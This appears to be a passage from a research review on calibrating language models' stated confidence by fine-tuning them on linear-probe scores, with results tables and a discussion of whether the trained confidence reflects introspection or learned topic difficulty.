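For example, Qwen named York as the first British European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training text kept York as the answer but gave the confidence as 66%.

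The table gives the results for Qwen. The familiar questions come from the trivia dataset used for training, and the unfamiliar results are averages over three other factual datasets. The squared-error row gives the results for the method of *ConfTuner*.

| Confidence signal | Familiar ECE | Familiar AUROC | Familiar Brier | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
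| Original verbal | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original verbal, isotonic | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on success rates | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Trained on answer agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.116 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Trained with squared-error loss | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
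| Trained on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| Probe on original model | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

Training on probe scores closed about 85% of the AUROC gap between verbal confidence and the probe on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Ministral's trained verbal confidence did slightly better than the probe on unfamiliar questions (AUROC 0.783 versus 0.774). A model can therefore express most of the probe's ranking in words. The probe kept a clearer advantage in calibration on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE was lower by 0.05 for Qwen and 0.04 for Ministral.

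On familiar questions, isotonic regression reduced ECE as much as any of the training methods. Training also improved ranking, and its calibration held up better on new datasets. Accuracy fell from 73% on the familiar questions to 26% on the unfamiliar ones, and a mapping fitted to the first group gave probabilities far too high for the second.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers trained Qwen on the same kind of responses but kept its original confidence numbers, ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.522 and AUROC was 0.723, close to the original values. The choice of base version raised accuracy by about two points, so the trained model and the probe scored slightly different sets of answers.

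The squared-error method had the highest AUROC on unfamiliar questions, including the probe's. Its lead over the probe came entirely from SimpleQA, where only about 5% of its answers were correct, and the result is from a single training run. Still, the result shows that a model trained on correctness labels, without probe scores, can learn to rank its answers about as well as a probe does. The model's stated confidence was less consistent, however: among responses that also gave a confidence during the reasoning, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

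### Why a less accurate target taught more

Training on probe scores worked better than training on success rates, although the success rates were more accurate. Xi and colleagues compared both with the model's accuracy on other samples of the same questions. The typical error was 0.08 for a success rate from ten answers and 0.19 for an average of ten probe scores.

To find out why, they tested the targets' ranking separately from their values. They trained one model on targets that combined the success rates' ranking of the responses with the probe's values. Its ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.233, no better than with ordinary success rates. They trained another on targets that combined the probe's ranking with the success rates' values, and its ECE was 0.145. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the probe ranked the training responses.

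The researchers suggest that the probe's ranking is easier to learn than a success rate because it depends only on information in the model's hidden states. A success rate can also reflect differences between questions that the hidden states don't encode. A model can memorize those differences for the training questions but can't predict them for new ones. If so, internal information would be helping, although the probe's ranking could also be easier to learn because it follows broad topics.

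The results with question-average targets give some support to the second explanation. These targets gave every response to a question the same score, so the model could not learn from them to tell right answers from wrong ones within a question. They still worked as well as the scores for individual responses, or slightly better. For Qwen, the two sets of targets were almost the same because the responses kept had scores close to their question's average. Qwen mostly learned to report how likely it was to answer the question correctly, not whether a particular answer was correct.

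The untrained signals also differed less within questions than in the pooled results. Qwen's original verbal confidence had a within-question AUROC of 0.596, about 0.05 below the probe's, while the pooled gaps were 0.08 to 0.12.

On multiple-choice questions, training on probe scores raised the AUROC of Qwen's verbal confidence from 0.729 to 0.854, almost equal to the probe's 0.857, and lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.023. But when Qwen chose the same wrong answer in all four orderings of the options, every confidence signal stayed high. The probe's confidence averaged 0.67 in these cases, so a model trained to repeat the probe's scores also repeats its mistakes.

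### A probe as the target for low-rank fine-tuning

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli tested eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, while average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. To improve discrimination, Cacioli used each model's probe scores as targets for LoRA fine-tuning.

In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained verbal confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probes' discrimination. This percentage depends on whether it is measured from zero or from chance. If it is the ratio of two AUROCs, confidence at chance (an AUROC of 0.5) would already recover 60% of the discrimination of a probe with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROCs after training are clearer evidence, and over six training runs each they averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

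At 70 billion parameters, the best result came from the probabilities of the confidence tokens rather than the number the model wrote, with an AUROC of 0.797, which closed 66% of the gap to the probe. On grade-school arithmetic, the same kind of measure reached an AUROC of 0.862, higher than the probe's. These results show that training made the information available in the output, but a user who sees only the written number wouldn't get all of it.

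The study reports a low ECE, 0.042, but only after Platt scaling, which needs its own labeled answers. Training on probe scores improved the ranking, but the scaling may account for much of the calibration.

Cacioli interprets the original failure as a routing problem, in which the model contains information about correctness that doesn't reach the position where the model states its confidence. To test this, Cacioli replaced the hidden states at that position with those from another run. This raised the stated confidence in some cases and lowered it in others, and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Replacing hidden states in the middle of the question had no such effect. The experiment locates the signal that controls stated confidence, but that signal could carry the model's uncertainty about its answer, the difficulty of the topic, or both.

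### What trained confidence tracks

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model learns when it trains on its own accuracy. They tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters together with a linear probe on the final hidden state, so the trained score is the output of a probe on a fine-tuned model, not verbal confidence. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' verbal confidence, but the two measures differ in both training and how confidence was read. The study is more informative about what the trained score tracks.

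They compared accuracy with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. For M options with probabilities p_i,

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Accuracy is 0.97 if the first option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. Confident errors therefore show whether a trained score tracks accuracy or consistency.

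On medical topics absent from training, the trained score of Qwen3.5-9B correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On multiplication by one-digit numbers, which was also absent from training, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy, but the training set included one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication.

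The same pattern appeared across the ten models. Scores trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but followed consistency on science and medicine. The score for an individual question was also closer to accuracy when the question resembled the training data and closer to consistency when it didn't. The researchers conclude that models learn both how well they do on familiar kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from their results, and how concentrated their own answer probabilities are.

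The second kind of information does come from the model's internal state, and it transfers to new subjects. But for multiple-choice questions, the token probabilities also provide it, without a probe or any training. It can't reveal an error that the model makes with high confidence, which fits the failure Xi and colleagues found when Qwen repeated the same wrong answer in every ordering.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* provides evidence that training can connect a model's internal uncertainty to its stated confidence. Llama 3.1 8B stated its confidence in one task and chose whether to answer a question or delegate it in another. Fine-tuning on the delegation choices also brought its stated confidence closer to the uncertainty in its answer probabilities. Changing hidden states along the relevant directions altered the stated confidence but left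 accuracy largely intact. These results support the claim that the model can report how uncertain its own answer is, but they don't show that it can recognize when a confident answer is wrong.

### Why equal performance doesn't establish introspection

Fine-tuning a model on correctness labels can teach it which topics it does badly on, and a probe can learn the same thing from those labels. For example, a model that does well on questions about capital cities and badly on questions about small villages could learn to state its success rate for each topic. It could then match a probe that had learned the same two rates, without using any information about its own answers.

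Xiao and colleagues found that one fine-tuned model predicted another model's correctness at least as well as that model predicted its own, so this explanation is hard to dismiss. The surface features that Xi and colleagues tested don't account for their results. A classifier that used response length, hesitation words, token probability and the original stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.858 on familiar questions and 0.697 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.928 and 0.783 for the trained model. But these features don't include the question's subject, which may be the most useful information for predicting difficulty.

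*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that most of a model's errors had low stated confidence after calibration training, and argued that the training had done more than rescale confidence. But lowering every stated confidence would also reduce confident errors. The argument therefore depends on correct answers keeping higher confidence than errors, which AUROC measures.

Changing what a model knows after its confidence training can help separate learned difficulty from self-knowledge. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) applies LoRA adapters trained for confidence to later versions of a model. In its early experiments, successful transfer depended on using the later model's own output layer instead of a separate one trained for confidence. If a later model has learned new facts about small villages, a memorized success rate for villages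 would be too low, while stated confidence based on the model's current internal state should rise on the questions it can now answer. Testing a frozen probe and a question-only predictor on the same questions would show whether the model's stated confidence follows the change better than they do.
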